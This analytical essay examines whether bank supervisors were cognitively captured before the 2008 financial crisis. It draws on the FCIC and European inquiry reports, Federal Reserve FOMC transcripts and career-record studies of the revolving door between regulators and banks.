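Around 2000, Fed staff proposed a pilot programme to examine the banks' finance companies. Edward Gramlich, the Fed governor who chaired its consumer committee, supported the idea, but it stalled. *Credit Expansion*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report, gives the reasons officials offered later. Sandra Braunstein, then on the Fed's staff, said that Fed chairman Alan Greenspan and others feared examinations would put these companies at a disadvantage against independent lenders, which the Fed did not supervise. Greenspan said the Fed lacked the resources. He also argued that an incomplete examination would be dangerous, since a lender could use it as a seal of approval.

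These are serious arguments, though each has an answer. The Fed earns its own income from the bonds it holds, so it could have paid for more examiners without asking Congress. The danger of giving lenders a false seal of approval is as much a reason to examine them properly as to leave them alone. Gramlich compared unsupervised lending to "a city with a murder law, but no cops on the beat", and he wanted to level the playing field by supervising all subprime lenders, which would have required a new law.

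Accounts differ on how hard Gramlich pushed. Zirkin (2009), testifying to Congress, cited a *New York Times* report that Gramlich had privately urged Fed examiners to investigate the lenders and that Greenspan had "rebuffed" him. Gramlich himself told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2007, "He was opposed to it, so I did not really pursue it." His account sounds more like the deference to superiors that Beim found in New York than like deference to lenders.

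In *Booms and busts*, his last address on the subject, Gramlich (2007) described subprime lending as a promising development, despite its problems, because it had allowed poorer and minority borrowers to get credit. He agreed with his colleagues that the market was worth having but disagreed about whether it needed policing. So an official could share much of the lenders' outlook and still see the danger.

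The Fed also had the power to write rules for every mortgage lender, under a 1994 law against abusive lending. Its staff proposed requiring lenders to consider whether a borrower could repay, whatever the value of the house. Officials rejected this and made smaller changes in December 2001. Fed economists estimated that these changes would raise the share of subprime first mortgages under the law's special protections from 9 percent to as much as 38 percent. The protections ended up covering only about 1 percent of subprime loans, probably in part because lenders changed their terms to avoid the rule. The Fed did not write a stronger rule until July 2008, a year after the subprime market shut down.

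The wrong forecast may have been an honest mistake, but the long delay in correcting it is harder to excuse. Critics told the Commission that the Fed had treated reports of abuse as mere anecdotes. Margot Saunders of the National Consumer Law Center recalled asking at a Fed meeting, "How many anecdotes makes it real?" Scott Alvarez, the Fed's general counsel, explained the inaction by saying that "the mind-set was that there should be no regulation" unless someone had already identified a problem.

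His explanation fits at least one case. Citigroup had recently bought a lender with a record of alleged abuses. When it then applied to take over another bank, the New York Fed investigated its subsidiary CitiFinancial, which the Fed later fined. Officials could act against a powerful bank when someone brought them a specific case, but they would not go looking for cases.

The Gramlich affair therefore provides fairly good evidence on two of the three questions about cognitive capture. Senior officials believed, as many lenders did, that the market would mostly police itself, and this belief affected what they did. It is much less clear that they got the belief from lenders. Alvarez blamed a general climate of opinion, and Greenspan was a leading advocate of that view, so banks had little need to persuade him.

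### The Commission's explanation and its critics

The Commission's majority blamed supervisors for trusting too much in markets and in banks' ability to police themselves, and for often lacking the political will to use their powers. It also blamed the industry for pressing for weaker rules. By the Commission's count, the financial sector spent $2.7 billion on federal lobbying between 1999 and 2008, and people and political committees connected with it gave over $1 billion to election campaigns. The majority did not work out how much belief, politics and money had each contributed.

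The four dissenters were the Commission's four Republicans, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Financial crisis panel finds many at fault*. One of them, Peter Wallison, wrote a 108-page dissent that blamed government intervention in housing, including support for the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. He argued that officials erred mainly by pursuing a political goal of wider home ownership.

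The other three, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, complained that the majority's report was "more an account of bad events than a focused explanation". In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Keith Hennessey* (2011), they asked how Greenspan's "deregulatory ideology" could also have caused supervision to fail across Europe, and how the structure of American investment banks could explain why midsize German banks bought too much American housing risk.

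This is a strong objection to any explanation that depends on Greenspan's personality or lobbying in Washington. It is a weaker objection to cognitive capture, because European supervisors had their own large banks to learn from. But it is also consistent with the rival explanation that officials and bankers had studied the same economics. The Commission's evidence was mostly American, so it could not distinguish between the two explanations.

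### Britain, Ireland and the IMF

European inquiries faced the same question. In Britain, depositors queued to withdraw their savings from Northern Rock in September 2007, and a year later the much larger HBOS had to be rescued. The FSA's internal auditors examined its supervision of Northern Rock. Adair Turner, who became the FSA's chairman in September 2008, then published a broader review of what had gone wrong, known as the Turner Review. The two agencies that replaced the FSA reported on HBOS in 2015. In Ireland, where the banks' losses nearly bankrupted the state, Patrick Honohan, the central bank's new governor, reported in 2010, and Peter Nyberg, a former Finnish official, reported in 2011. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) monitors its member countries' economies, and in 2011 its Independent Evaluation Office explained why the IMF had given so little warning.

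| Inquiry | What its writers mainly blamed |
|---|---|
| FSA audit on Northern Rock (2008) | Lack of skill and resources: thin staffing, weak management, poor follow-up |
| Turner Review (2009) | A shared belief in self-correcting markets; Turner separately described political pressure |
| HBOS report (2015) | Too much trust in the bank's managers, too few resources and political pressure for a "light touch" |
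| Honohan (2010) | Deference to the banks, together with a lack of skilled staff |
| Nyberg (2011) | Groupthink, in the banks and the public authorities alike |
| IMF evaluators (2011) | Groupthink and "intellectual capture", with weak analysis and some political constraint |

The FSA's auditors found that the agency had assessed Northern Rock early in 2006, set no programme for reducing its risks, and put off the next full assessment for three years. They also found that supervisors did not follow up on how vulnerable the bank would be if markets changed, and that managers did not check the supervisors' work closely enough. All of this could have happened without cognitive capture, but thin staffing may itself result from a belief that banks will look after themselves and so need few supervisors.

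Turner described the FSA's approach as resting on the belief that markets generally correct themselves and that a bank's own managers are best placed to judge its risks. Its supervisors had therefore focused much more on whether a bank had proper systems and procedures than on whether its business was sound. Beim and McCurdy identified almost the same two assumptions in New York a few months later. Turner did not think the FSA had invented these assumptions. He told a parliamentary committee in February 2009 that the political pressure had been over why the FSA was so heavy and intrusive, rather than why it was not challenging banks' business models.

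The theory of cognitive capture can easily miss industry influence that reaches supervisors through ministers. A supervisor might doubt what the banks told her and still go easy on them because ministers admired the banks and wanted London to attract more. If the ministers had got their view from the banks, the industry would have influenced supervision without persuading any supervisors.

Honohan came closest to blaming capture. He judged that Irish supervision had been "excessively deferential and accommodating" towards the banks, and that officials did not persist when a bank failed to fix a problem. They checked a bank's governance and procedures but did too little to measure the risk in its loans themselves. The law also made the supervisory authority responsible for promoting Ireland's financial industry, so officials were expected to have some sympathy for banks.

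Nyberg studied many of the same events and put more weight on groupthink, by which he meant that people adopt the views of those around them without being convinced. He found it within the banks as well as among officials. This complicates the usual account of capture, in which banks pass their views to supervisors. If bankers were copying one another, and officials were copying both bankers and each other, the industry may not have had a settled view to pass on. Even so, the banks gained from the shared mistake while the boom lasted, and officials had few sources that would have corrected it.

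The IMF's evaluators used the phrase "intellectual capture" to describe IMF economists who had been too impressed by the reputation and expertise of the authorities in the largest advanced economies. The IMF does not supervise banks, and the evaluators meant capture by governments and central banks. Some of the economists also felt that they could not speak freely about the policies of the IMF's most powerful members, so here too people had reasons of both belief and self-interest to agree with the authorities.

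The case also shows how a view could spread beyond the officials who deal with banks. If a national supervisor trusts a bank, and the IMF trusts the supervisor, three institutions will appear to agree when only one has looked at the loans. This produces correlated error, meaning mistakes that assessors share because they rely on the same data, methods or assumptions. An outsider who took the IMF's approval as independent confirmation would have been misled.

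### How far to trust the inquiries

The inquiries may suffer from correlated error. Turner, Beim and the Commission all found too much faith in self-correcting markets, but their agreement may not be independent confirmation. By 2009 that explanation was in the newspapers, which both investigators and witnesses had read, so a supervisor asked what had gone wrong may have repeated it.

Hindsight makes this worse, because the investigators knew which banks had failed and looked for faults in how officials had supervised them. They seldom looked as closely at banks that survived. If supervisors had been just as deferential to those banks, deference would not explain why some banks failed and others survived, though it could still have weakened the whole system. Warnings also look clearer afterwards because people forget the ones that came to nothing.

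Many of the witnesses had reputations to protect. In *Testimony of Alan Greenspan* (2010), Greenspan told the Commission that the roots of the crisis were international and went back to 1989, which made his own decisions about American mortgage lenders seem less important. He may have been right, but he was not a neutral judge. "Groupthink" and "the climate of the times" are also comfortable explanations for officials, since they spread the blame over everyone.

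"Capture" is a less comfortable word, as the attempt to remove Beim's footnote shows. The footnote is more believable because people inside the New York Fed had reason to leave it out. Gramlich's admission that he had not really pursued his proposal is more believable for a similar reason. Turner's and Honohan's criticisms of their own institutions fall somewhere in between, because both men had arrived too late to be responsible for the failures and risked little by being frank about their predecessors.

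The institutions also had an interest in the findings. The Federal Reserve's *FRB New York Operations Review Internal Team Scope Memorandum* (2009) rated the New York Fed's strategic risk as "high and increasing" because Congress was scrutinising the Fed's role in supervision. An agency under that scrutiny would rather hear that its culture needs changing than that it should lose its powers. Beim concluded that the culture needed changing, and a year later Congress gave the Fed more authority. Nothing suggests that he softened his findings, but the New York Fed had chosen him and set the question he investigated.

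The Commission was more independent of the agencies but more exposed to politics. Congress had passed its main reform law, the Dodd-Frank Act, in July 2010, six months before the Commission reported, so both parties already had a position to defend. Republicans later investigated the Commission, and House Oversight Committee Democrats (2011) published a report in reply.

For these reasons, the inquiries are better evidence of what supervisors did than of why they did it. The 1998 policy on finance companies and the long gap in the supervision of Northern Rock are documented, so they do not depend on anyone's memory or motives. Officials' explanations after the crash are much weaker evidence. Their statements in meetings before the crash, when they did not know the outcome, are a better guide to what they believed, and transcripts are available for the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee.

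## What the Federal Reserve's transcripts show

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets American interest rates. It meets eight times a year, and the Fed publishes a word-for-word transcript of each meeting about five years later. Seven governors from Washington and the presidents of the twelve regional Reserve Banks take part, although only five of the presidents vote at a time. In 2005 these officials discussed house prices in private, without knowing that prices were about to fall.

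The transcripts are not a perfectly candid record, because members have known since 1993 that outsiders would eventually read them. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) compared the committee's discussions before and after that change. In theory, publication should make members prepare better (discipline) but also make them less willing to stand out (conformity). The paper found evidence of both effects, and discipline seemed to be the stronger. Because of conformity, though, some members may have kept doubts to themselves in 2005. The transcripts are also unlikely to reveal material capture, since an official who wanted to do a bank a favour would hardly have said so on the record. They are more useful for studying shared beliefs, which people often reveal without meaning to.

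### What the committee talked about

Golub, Kaya and Reay (2015), an economist, a political scientist and a sociologist at Swarthmore College, made one of the fullest studies of the transcripts from before the crisis. For *What Were They Thinking?*, they counted key words in the transcripts of every FOMC meeting from 2003 to 2007 and read several meetings closely. They also examined the staff's briefing papers and searched a catalogue of the Fed's speeches and research, which grew by 1,200 to 1,500 documents a year.

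Words related to inflation usually came up hundreds of times in a meeting, and words related to growth nearly as often. But until 2007 members rarely mentioned subprime mortgages, collateralised debt obligations (securities built from slices of other securities, often mortgage ones) or credit default swaps (contracts that insure the holder against a default). Between 2002 and 2004, only two to four documents a year in the catalogue touched on subprime lending or mortgage securities.

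These counts are imperfect evidence, because the committee's job was to set interest rates, so it would naturally talk about inflation, and officials may have discussed mortgage securities in other meetings. But the Fed was also responsible for financial stability, and had already seen how a single firm could threaten it. In 1998 it had arranged a rescue of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose founders included famous finance theorists and a former Fed governor. The fund had borrowed enormous sums to bet that prices would behave as its models predicted. At the time, Governor Laurence Meyer told the committee that it should study the episode, and complained that reporters had known more about the fund than he did. Between 1999 and 2006, members mentioned the episode at meetings only twice, in passing.

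The committee discussed housing at length in June 2005, after newspapers had begun to raise concerns about a bubble. Five staff members gave presentations, and they disagreed. Joshua Gallin thought houses might be overvalued by as much as 20 percent, because prices were so high compared with rents. Richard Peach said the rise in prices could have sound causes. Andreas Lehnert was reassured because rising prices had given borrowers more equity, which made their mortgages safer. His argument was partly circular, since that equity would disappear if prices fell.

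Several members were uneasy. Jack Guynn, president of the Atlanta Fed, said that his supervision staff thought the property market in parts of Florida was "an accident waiting to happen". Governor Susan Bies pointed out that the share of new loans with adjustable rates had risen from 16 to 50 percent in a year. She also said it was hard for supervisors to criticise banks for making risky loans, because the banks were selling the new mortgages to investors and the risk was apparently no longer on their books. Governor Mark Olson wondered whether the investors would be the last to notice what they had bought.

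The meeting nevertheless ended calmly. Michael Moskow of the Chicago Fed "found the information comforting", and by the second day even Bies was "not overly concerned", because banks had record profits and what she called "a huge cushion" of capital. The committee had heard most of the relevant facts three years before the crash: that prices might be too high, that loans were getting riskier and that nobody was sure where the losses would fall.

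In December 2006, with housing already weak, the committee also took reassurance from the idea of a two-track economy, in which housing and car-making were struggling and everything else was healthy. Ben Bernanke, who had succeeded Greenspan as chairman that year, said that the weak part was about 15 percent of the economy. On that estimate, a 10 percent fall in the weak sectors' output would directly reduce total output by only 1.5 percent. The arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out the fact that houses were also the security for trillions of dollars of debt, much of it held by firms with very little capital. Losses on that debt could therefore spread to businesses that had nothing to do with building.

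### Cleaning up afterwards

Golub and colleagues tested four explanations for the Fed's lack of concern: capture by the industry, Greenspan's free-market ideology, unrealistic academic models, and the committee's own routines. They found no sign of corruption, but admit they would hardly expect to find any in documents written for eventual publication. They considered cognitive capture "much more plausible" and thought it consistent with the other three explanations. Cognitive capture is therefore hard to test, because evidence for the other explanations does little to support it or rule it out.

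They think ideology is too simple an explanation. Greenspan himself warned in a 2005 speech that the failure of a big derivatives dealer could cause losses across the market, and FOMC members openly disagreed about whether there was a housing bubble. But they mostly shared a confidence that the Fed could limit the damage if a bubble burst. Bernanke had argued in academic papers with Mark Gertler that a central bank should concentrate on inflation and not try to correct the prices of shares or houses. The stock-market bubble of the late 1990s seemed to support this view. After it burst, the Fed cut interest rates, and the recession that followed was mild. In 2004 Greenspan concluded that "addressing the bubble's consequences rather than the bubble itself" had apparently worked.

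But the dot-com crash was a poor guide to a housing crash because, as Golub and his co-authors point out in their summary for VoxEU, it did not involve the same borrowing and securitisation. When shares fall, an investor who bought them with her own money loses wealth, but the loss mostly stays with her. A firm may instead have bought mortgage securities with overnight loans. If those securities fall in value, it may be unable to repay its lenders, who may then be unable to repay theirs.

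This confidence suited the banks well, since it meant that the Fed would leave them alone in a boom and help them in a bust, but the banks weren't necessarily its source. Two economists had made the case for it in published papers, and the Fed's own experience supported it.

Routine made it harder for doubts to change anyone's mind. Members spoke in turn for about five minutes each, so one member's worry might get no answer from the next. In September 2005 Bies asked pointed questions about the new markets in mortgage securities. Greenspan spoke next and asked, "Shall we break for coffee?" Members also wanted to agree on an interest rate and present a united position in public, and they could spend a long time on the wording of a single sentence in their statement.

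Committee members relied heavily on the Greenbook, the staff's forecast, which Meyer jokingly called an extra member of the committee. About 60 percent of the references to it between 2005 and 2007 were supportive, and only about 15 percent were critical. The first figure slightly overstates support because it includes members who cited a forecast without questioning it. The main section of the January 2006 Greenbook gave 3 of its 51 pages to finance. The forecasts came from a model in which house prices affected the economy mainly by making consumers feel richer or poorer. In September 2007 the Fed's research director, David Stockton, told the committee that much of what had happened in the markets "doesn't even directly feed into our models".

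Perhaps the most revealing routine was holding meetings without senior bank supervisors. Between 1996 and 2007, senior staff from the Fed's supervision division attended only the 1998 meeting on the hedge fund, the 2005 discussion of housing and the last two meetings of 2007. In March 2008, Eric Rosengren, president of the Boston Fed, said it was great to see some bank supervisors at the table and suggested inviting them more often.

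This counts against the theory that officials absorb the banks' outlook through contact. If contact were the main cause, the people who dealt with banks most should have been the least worried. Yet Guynn's warning came from his supervision staff, and the two governors who asked the hardest questions about mortgage securities were both former bankers. Bies had managed risk at a bank in Tennessee, and Olson had run a small one in Minnesota. Three examples cannot settle the matter, and Beim found plenty of deference among examiners in New York. But they suggest that officials who deal with banks can learn what to worry about as well as whom to trust.

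Before each of the committee's meetings, the regional Reserve Banks collect remarks from local businesses in a report called the Beige Book. In the four editions that Golub and colleagues checked, from 2005 and 2006, manufacturers, shopkeepers and other non-financial businesses appeared about seven times as often as people in finance. If bankers shaped the committee's view of the economy, they did so mostly outside this report.

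### Macroeconomics as a frame

A second group of researchers, the sociologists Fligstein, Brundage and Schultz (2017), blames economics itself in *Seeing Like the Fed*. They argue that the committee understood events through a frame, a set of ideas people use to judge which facts matter and how they fit together. The committee's main frame was macroeconomics, which deals with totals such as output, employment and inflation. It gave members no ready way to connect foreclosures, the securities built from mortgages and the danger to the wider economy.

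An earlier version of the study, *Why the Federal Reserve Failed to See the Financial Crisis of 2008*, applied topic modelling to the transcripts from 2000 to 2008. In topic modelling, a computer groups words that often occur together. "Foreclosure" and "subprime" might form one group, for example, and "inflation" and "wages" another. Researchers then decide what each group is about and measure how much of each meeting it takes up. Macroeconomic topics dominated throughout. The issues that made up the crisis appeared, but in separate groups, and a close reading of the transcripts supported the same conclusion.

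Members knew about subprime loans and had most of the other pieces, but they discussed them one at a time. This separation matters more than the low counts because it suggests that lack of information was not their main problem. Fligstein and colleagues also found that members tended to interpret uncomfortable facts positively or treat them as normal. The discussion of a two-track economy in December 2006 seems a good example, since members took the collapse in housing as a reason to notice how well everything else was doing.

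Topic modelling cannot show that macroeconomics caused the separation. A committee that sets interest rates would use macroeconomic language whatever its members believed about banks, and an agenda that takes subjects one at a time would keep those subjects apart in the transcript. To distinguish the effect of the macroeconomic frame from that of the agenda, it would help to see how the same people talked about mortgages in a meeting about bank supervision.

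Abolafia's *Stewards of the Market* (2020), which covers 15 meetings and conference calls from August 2007 to December 2008, gives more weight to how the committee's thinking changed. According to a review by Jürgenmeyer (2020), Abolafia agrees that a macroeconomic frame dominated and made the committee slow to act. In the summer of 2007 most members expected markets to restore order by themselves. But he describes growing doubt that autumn, then hurried improvisation as the investment banks Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers failed, and finally real learning. By December 2008 the committee had cut interest rates almost to zero and turned to buying bonds on a huge scale.

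If Abolafia is right, members' beliefs were mistaken but open to correction. This is more consistent with members having adopted the banks' picture of reality than with their having adopted the banks' aims. But the evidence doesn't clearly separate the two, because in late 2008 the economy needed low interest rates and emergency lending, and the banks wanted them too. Members would probably have voted for these measures in either case.

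The transcripts also leave room for the view that training in economics helped officials understand the crisis. In Equitable Growth's *Reading the Federal Reserve's 2008 Meeting Transcripts*, the economist Brad DeLong picks out five people who broadly understood what was happening in 2008: Rosengren, William Dudley, Janet Yellen, Frederic Mishkin and Donald Kohn. All five had doctorates in economics. DeLong thinks that a monetary economist can clearly see how a failing bank may turn a boom into a panic, while others see the same events only dimly. His list makes it hard to believe that economics blinded everyone who had studied it. But some economists were critical of intervention, including Charles Plosser of the Philadelphia Fed, an academic who usually opposed drastic measures.

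### Did the banks and the Fed learn it from the same teachers?

These studies raise a serious problem for the theory of cognitive capture because they support the rival explanation that officials and bankers had learned the same economics. That economics could have shaped the thinking of both groups, as it did at Long-Term Capital Management, where the theorists themselves became traders.

Dividing the shared outlook into separate beliefs makes the problem easier to handle, because the beliefs may have different sources.

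| What many officials believed | Possible source outside the banks | Possible route from the banks |
|---|---|---|
| The Fed can clean up after a bubble | Academic papers, and the mild recession of 2001 | None obvious |
| Housing affects the economy mainly through consumer spending | The Fed's own forecasting model | None obvious |
| Self-interest keeps banks prudent | Free-market economics | Bankers' assurances about their own controls |
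| Securitisation has moved the risk off the banks' books | Theories of how markets spread risk | The banks' own accounts and data |

The case for capture is weak for the beliefs in the first two rows. Banks did not design the Fed's model, and according to Golub and colleagues, the Fed's researchers had their own reasons to work on abstract models, since some Reserve Banks based pay on publications in academic journals. The belief in the last row is the best candidate for capture, because an official can learn from an economics textbook why spreading risk is useful, but needs Citigroup's own figures to know how much risk it still has.

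The mistake was also common outside government. The New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, later admitted that the bank's forecasters had failed to predict the recession, "like most private sector forecasters". A shared education in economics could explain this agreement, but so could the spread of the industry's optimism to the Fed, since many private forecasters work for banks.

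A debate in August 2005 offers better evidence. The Kansas City Fed devoted that year's symposium at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, to Greenspan's legacy. There, Raghuram Rajan, the IMF's chief economist, presented *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* (2005), in which he warned that changes in finance might have left economies more exposed to turmoil than before. Investment managers earned more by chasing short-term profits and copying one another, which gave them a reason to take risks that might end in catastrophe. Rajan proposed market-friendly ways to change their incentives.

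Rajan's paper met a hostile reception. In *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper*, Kohn (2005), then a Fed governor, defended what he called the "Greenspan doctrine", a belief that private interest and new technology generally serve the public when the economy is stable. Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, called Rajan's premise "slightly Luddite". In Walker's interview *Raghuram Rajan*, Rajan recalled that his critics thought he wanted to bring back overregulated banking. He said "regulation was a bad word in much of the United States" at the time, and people expected financial firms to govern themselves.

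This supports the view that economics was the common source, because the people who defended the banks were economists and officials with a theory to protect. But it is also a problem for that view, because Rajan was a mainstream economist who used the profession's ordinary tools to argue about pay and incentives. Officials could find both a warning and reassurance in economics, so their preference for the reassurance still needs explaining. They may have had good intellectual reasons, or the Fed's record under Greenspan may have been too impressive to doubt. But Kwak's theory, in which capture reinforces arguments that are already respectable, predicts the same choice, since both arguments at Jackson Hole were respectable.

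In October 2008, Greenspan told a committee of the House of Representatives that he had "made a mistake in presuming that the self-interest of organizations", especially banks, made them the best protectors of their own shareholders. He also said that he had an ideology, which was that free, competitive markets were by far the best way to organise an economy. He said this after the event, but he was admitting an error, and the policies he had supported for years were consistent with the belief he described.

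He seems to have held that belief on principle, but he gave another reason for trusting the banks, which was that their loan officers "knew far more about the risks involved" than even the Fed's best regulators could. Any bank would like its supervisor to think this. It may have been true, but it didn't account for what the loan officers would do with their knowledge once their employers could sell the loans. An official who believes it is also less likely to check, and so has few chances to find out that he was wrong.

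### Buiter against Blinder

Three years after Rajan's warning, Buiter brought his charge of cognitive capture to the same symposium. The Fed, he said, "listens to Wall Street and believes what it hears". He judged that it had done worse than the European Central Bank and the Bank of England at keeping the economy stable and at preventing future crises, though he thought the Bank of England had been worst at handling the immediate crisis. He suspected that this was because the Fed supervised banks and the other two did not. As a result, in his view, the Fed cut interest rates too readily whenever Wall Street was frightened, and lent to financial firms on terms that would encourage reckless behaviour later.

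Three central banks are too few to test this idea, since they also differed in their legal aims and relations with politicians. Buiter himself offered a second explanation, that the Fed was the least independent of the three and feared interference from Congress.

Stanley Fischer, the governor of the Bank of Israel, opened the discussion by holding up a fire extinguisher. Mishkin, then a Fed governor, complained of "unguided missiles". Alan Blinder, a Princeton economist and former Fed vice chairman, was an official discussant. He thought the Fed's performance was not flawless but was "pretty good under the circumstances", according to a press report reproduced by Jesse's Crossroads Cafe (2008). Buiter later thanked Blinder in a footnote for showing that one can be "extremely funny and quite wrong".

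Blinder was not a neutral judge, because he had served at the Fed and had written a paper with Ricardo Reis for the 2005 symposium that treated mopping up after bubbles as part of Greenspan's legacy. Many attendees in 2008 still agreed with this approach. Macroblog's *Deep questions from Jackson Hole* (2008), a report from the Atlanta Fed, describes a common view that one can prepare for financial turmoil only imperfectly and must clean up afterwards. It adds that this "feels a bit costly at the moment".

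Events soon supported Blinder on one important point. Buiter had accused the Fed of overestimating how much the economy would suffer as financial firms cut their borrowing. The revised version of his paper is dated 14 September 2008, the day before Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, and the recession became the worst since the 1930s. The researchers who later read the transcripts mostly criticised the Fed for reacting too slowly, which is nearly the opposite of Buiter's complaint. Wall Street had an interest in sounding the alarm in 2008, but the alarm was justified, so an official who believed it could have been both captured and right.

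The transcripts do contain something close to what Buiter described. In March 2008 Timothy Geithner, president of the New York Fed, told the committee that it was very hard to judge that the banking system as a whole was short of capital, and that there was "nothing more dangerous" than feeding concerns about its basic strength. Yet Jürgenmeyer lists him with Bernanke among those who argued most often for fast and drastic action. A troubled bank usually insists that it is sound and needs only a loan to get through the panic. Someone who believed that claim would, like Geithner, doubt that the banks lacked capital and still urge the Fed to help them.

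But there are other explanations. A central banker has good reason not to spread alarm during a panic, and Geithner could have learned the dangers of acting too slowly when he worked at the Treasury during the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing what bankers had told him and how thoroughly he had checked it. Those conversations took place outside the committee's meetings, so its transcripts don't include them.

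## Career records, surveys and experiments on the revolving door

An official's CV shows where she worked before and after her time at an agency, regardless of what she remembers or admits about her motives. Researchers can use CVs to study thousands of careers and to compare officials who came from the industry with colleagues who did not, a comparison that interviews and transcripts rarely allow. But moving between an agency and a bank could affect an official's work in several ways, some of which would make her stricter. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) describes a largely binary debate, in which one side expects tougher enforcement and the other expects capture, and argues that the revolving door is not a uniform practice.

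### Three explanations

The usual accusation is quid pro quo, a form of material capture in which a supervisor goes easy on a bank, whether or not she believes it is sound, and the bank rewards her with a job. If this is common, banks should hire the more lenient officials, and those officials should be most lenient shortly before they leave.

Under regulatory schooling, the incentive is almost the opposite. Banks may hire former supervisors for their knowledge of the rules. A supervisor who wants such a job then gains by enforcing the rules strictly, because she learns more about them and gives banks more reason to want her help. She gains even more if the rules are complicated, so the harm to the public comes from needless complexity rather than leniency.

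Only socialisation, the influence of a supervisor's earlier career, is a form of cognitive capture. A former banker may be more lenient than her colleagues because she still thinks like a banker, even if she never means to return to banking.

| Explanation | Who would be lenient | When | What a ban on taking bank jobs would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quid pro quo | Officials who want a bank job | Mostly just before they leave | Reduce leniency |
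| Regulatory schooling | Nobody in particular; ambitious officials would be strict | – | Remove one reason to be strict |
| Socialisation | Officials who used to work at banks | From their first day, perhaps for good | Very little |

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. In a paper published in 1986, Jeffrey Cohen studied votes at the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting and telephones. He found that commissioners who had worked in the industry supported it more throughout their time in office, as Veltrop and de Haan (2014) report in *I Just Cannot Get You Out of My Head*, a paper on Dutch financial supervisors. That looks like socialisation, though presidents may also have picked industry people who already held those views. Cohen also found that commissioners who later took industry jobs voted more favourably to the industry in their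 final year, which looks like quid pro quo. To separate the explanations, he needed to know each commissioner's past job, next job and votes. Researchers have seldom had all three for bank supervisors, whose decisions are mostly confidential.

### The careers of 34,000 officials

The largest study of bank supervisors' careers is *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014). The standard American labour surveys include too few bank examiners to study, so the economists collected CVs from a professional networking website. They followed the job moves, from 1988 to 2013, of 34,064 people who had worked at some point for the Federal Reserve, the FDIC, the OCC, the OTS or a state banking regulator.

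Officials tended to leave for the private sector in good times, and the agencies gained staff from it in bad times. In the 1990s, outside recessions, about 3.5 percent of the people in the sample left for the private sector in an average year, with a peak of 5 percent. The flow into the agencies stayed near 3 percent until the mid-2000s and rose after the crisis. Agencies therefore lose people fastest during a boom, when banks are likely to be making their worst loans.

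Moves through the revolving door, in both directions, came to about 9 percent a year, less than half the rate at which comparable people changed jobs within the private sector. But officials' stays were getting shorter. About 88 percent of those who joined an agency in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64 percent in 2008. Officials with postgraduate degrees stayed about two years less than others, a large difference when the median stay was six years.

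The 64 percent is an estimate from a straight line fitted to the whole period, which falls by 1.2 percentage points a year, not a count of the people who joined in 2008. The line may also be too steep, because someone who spent a single year at the FDIC in 1988 could easily have dropped it from her CV by 2013. Such omissions would make the officials of 1988 look more loyal than they were.

Lucca and colleagues then used these career records to test for quid pro quo. They counted the harshest public measures each federal agency took in each state and year: orders to stop unsafe practices, mandatory restrictions on banks short of capital, and the removal of deposit insurance. They reasoned that if banks reward leniency, fewer officials should leave for the private sector when their agency is harsh.

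Lucca and colleagues estimate that when an agency took about seven more enforcement measures than usual in a state, the share of people leaving it rose by roughly 0.3 percentage points and the share joining rose by about 1.7 points. They think regulatory schooling explains both results, because people join to learn the rules when enforcement is heavy and leave when that knowledge is most valuable. They also cite their earlier work with Sumit Agarwal, which found that state supervisors who gave banks harsher ratings were more likely to move to the private sector.

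This is reasonable evidence against the idea that banks shun strict agencies when they hire, but weak evidence against quid pro quo between one official and one bank. Suppose that an agency has 100 examiners, of whom 20 are lenient. In a year with little enforcement, three lenient examiners and one strict one leave for banks. In a year with more enforcement, three lenient examiners and two strict ones leave. Departures rise with enforcement, as they did in the real data. But 15 percent of the lenient examiners get a bank job each year, compared with at most 2.5 percent of the strict ones. The study could not detect this because it did not measure how lenient each official was.

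In *Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2015), a summary for Liberty Street Economics, the same three economists mention this second version of quid pro quo, in which an official's leniency leads to a good job. They warn against treating their findings as conclusive, and in the paper itself they call the evidence "admittedly naïve".

The data have other limits. The sample covers everyone who worked at these agencies, and most of the CVs came from the Federal Reserve, which employs many people who never examine a bank. The study also put all private-sector jobs in one category, so an FDIC accountant who left to work for a hospital would count the same as an examiner who left for Citigroup. Agencies also hire staff and punish banks when local banks are failing, so bank failures could produce the link between enforcement and hiring even if nobody joined for the schooling.

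The test has even less to do with socialisation, which concerns whether former bankers supervise differently, because Lucca and colleagues did not compare former bankers' decisions with anyone else's. An examiner who shares the banks' outlook might stay at her agency until she retires, so counting departures would not reveal her outlook. She might also be strict in some ways and captured in others. She could insist on perfect paperwork, as regulatory schooling would lead her to, while sincerely agreeing with the bank that its mortgage securities were safe.

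Regulatory schooling could even make cognitive capture more likely. If complicated rules improve officials' career prospects, officials will have less reason to resist them, and Kwak expects officials to rely more on the industry's judgment when issues are complex. A supervisor who favoured such rules might end up with ones that only the banks' own experts fully understood.

### What happens when banks hire former officials

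Researchers can also test for quid pro quo by studying the firms that do the hiring. Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, studied executives of American financial firms from 2001 to 2015. The number of top executives per firm who had worked for a financial regulator rose by 24 percent over the period. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* cites Shive and Forster's finding that 31 percent of 994 publicly traded financial firms had at least one such person on the board or in senior management.

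On the day a firm announced one of these appointments, its shares rose by an average of 0.6 percent more than those of its industry, and by 0.8 percent more if the newcomer was joining the board or becoming one of the top three executives. Former officials also earned a salary premium. Both results are equally consistent with quid pro quo, in which firms would pay for favours and investors would welcome them, and with regulatory schooling.

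The changes at firms after they hired former regulators favour regulatory schooling. In the quarter after the appointment, the swings in the firm's share price that market movements did not explain shrank by about 7.5 percent of their average size. The firm also borrowed less relative to its assets. The effects were mostly stronger for people from the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the OCC, which monitor how much risk firms take. They did not appear when a firm hired someone from an agency that did not regulate it. Shive and Forster suggest that firms often hired former officials because they needed to reduce their risks, perhaps after their regulator had told them to.

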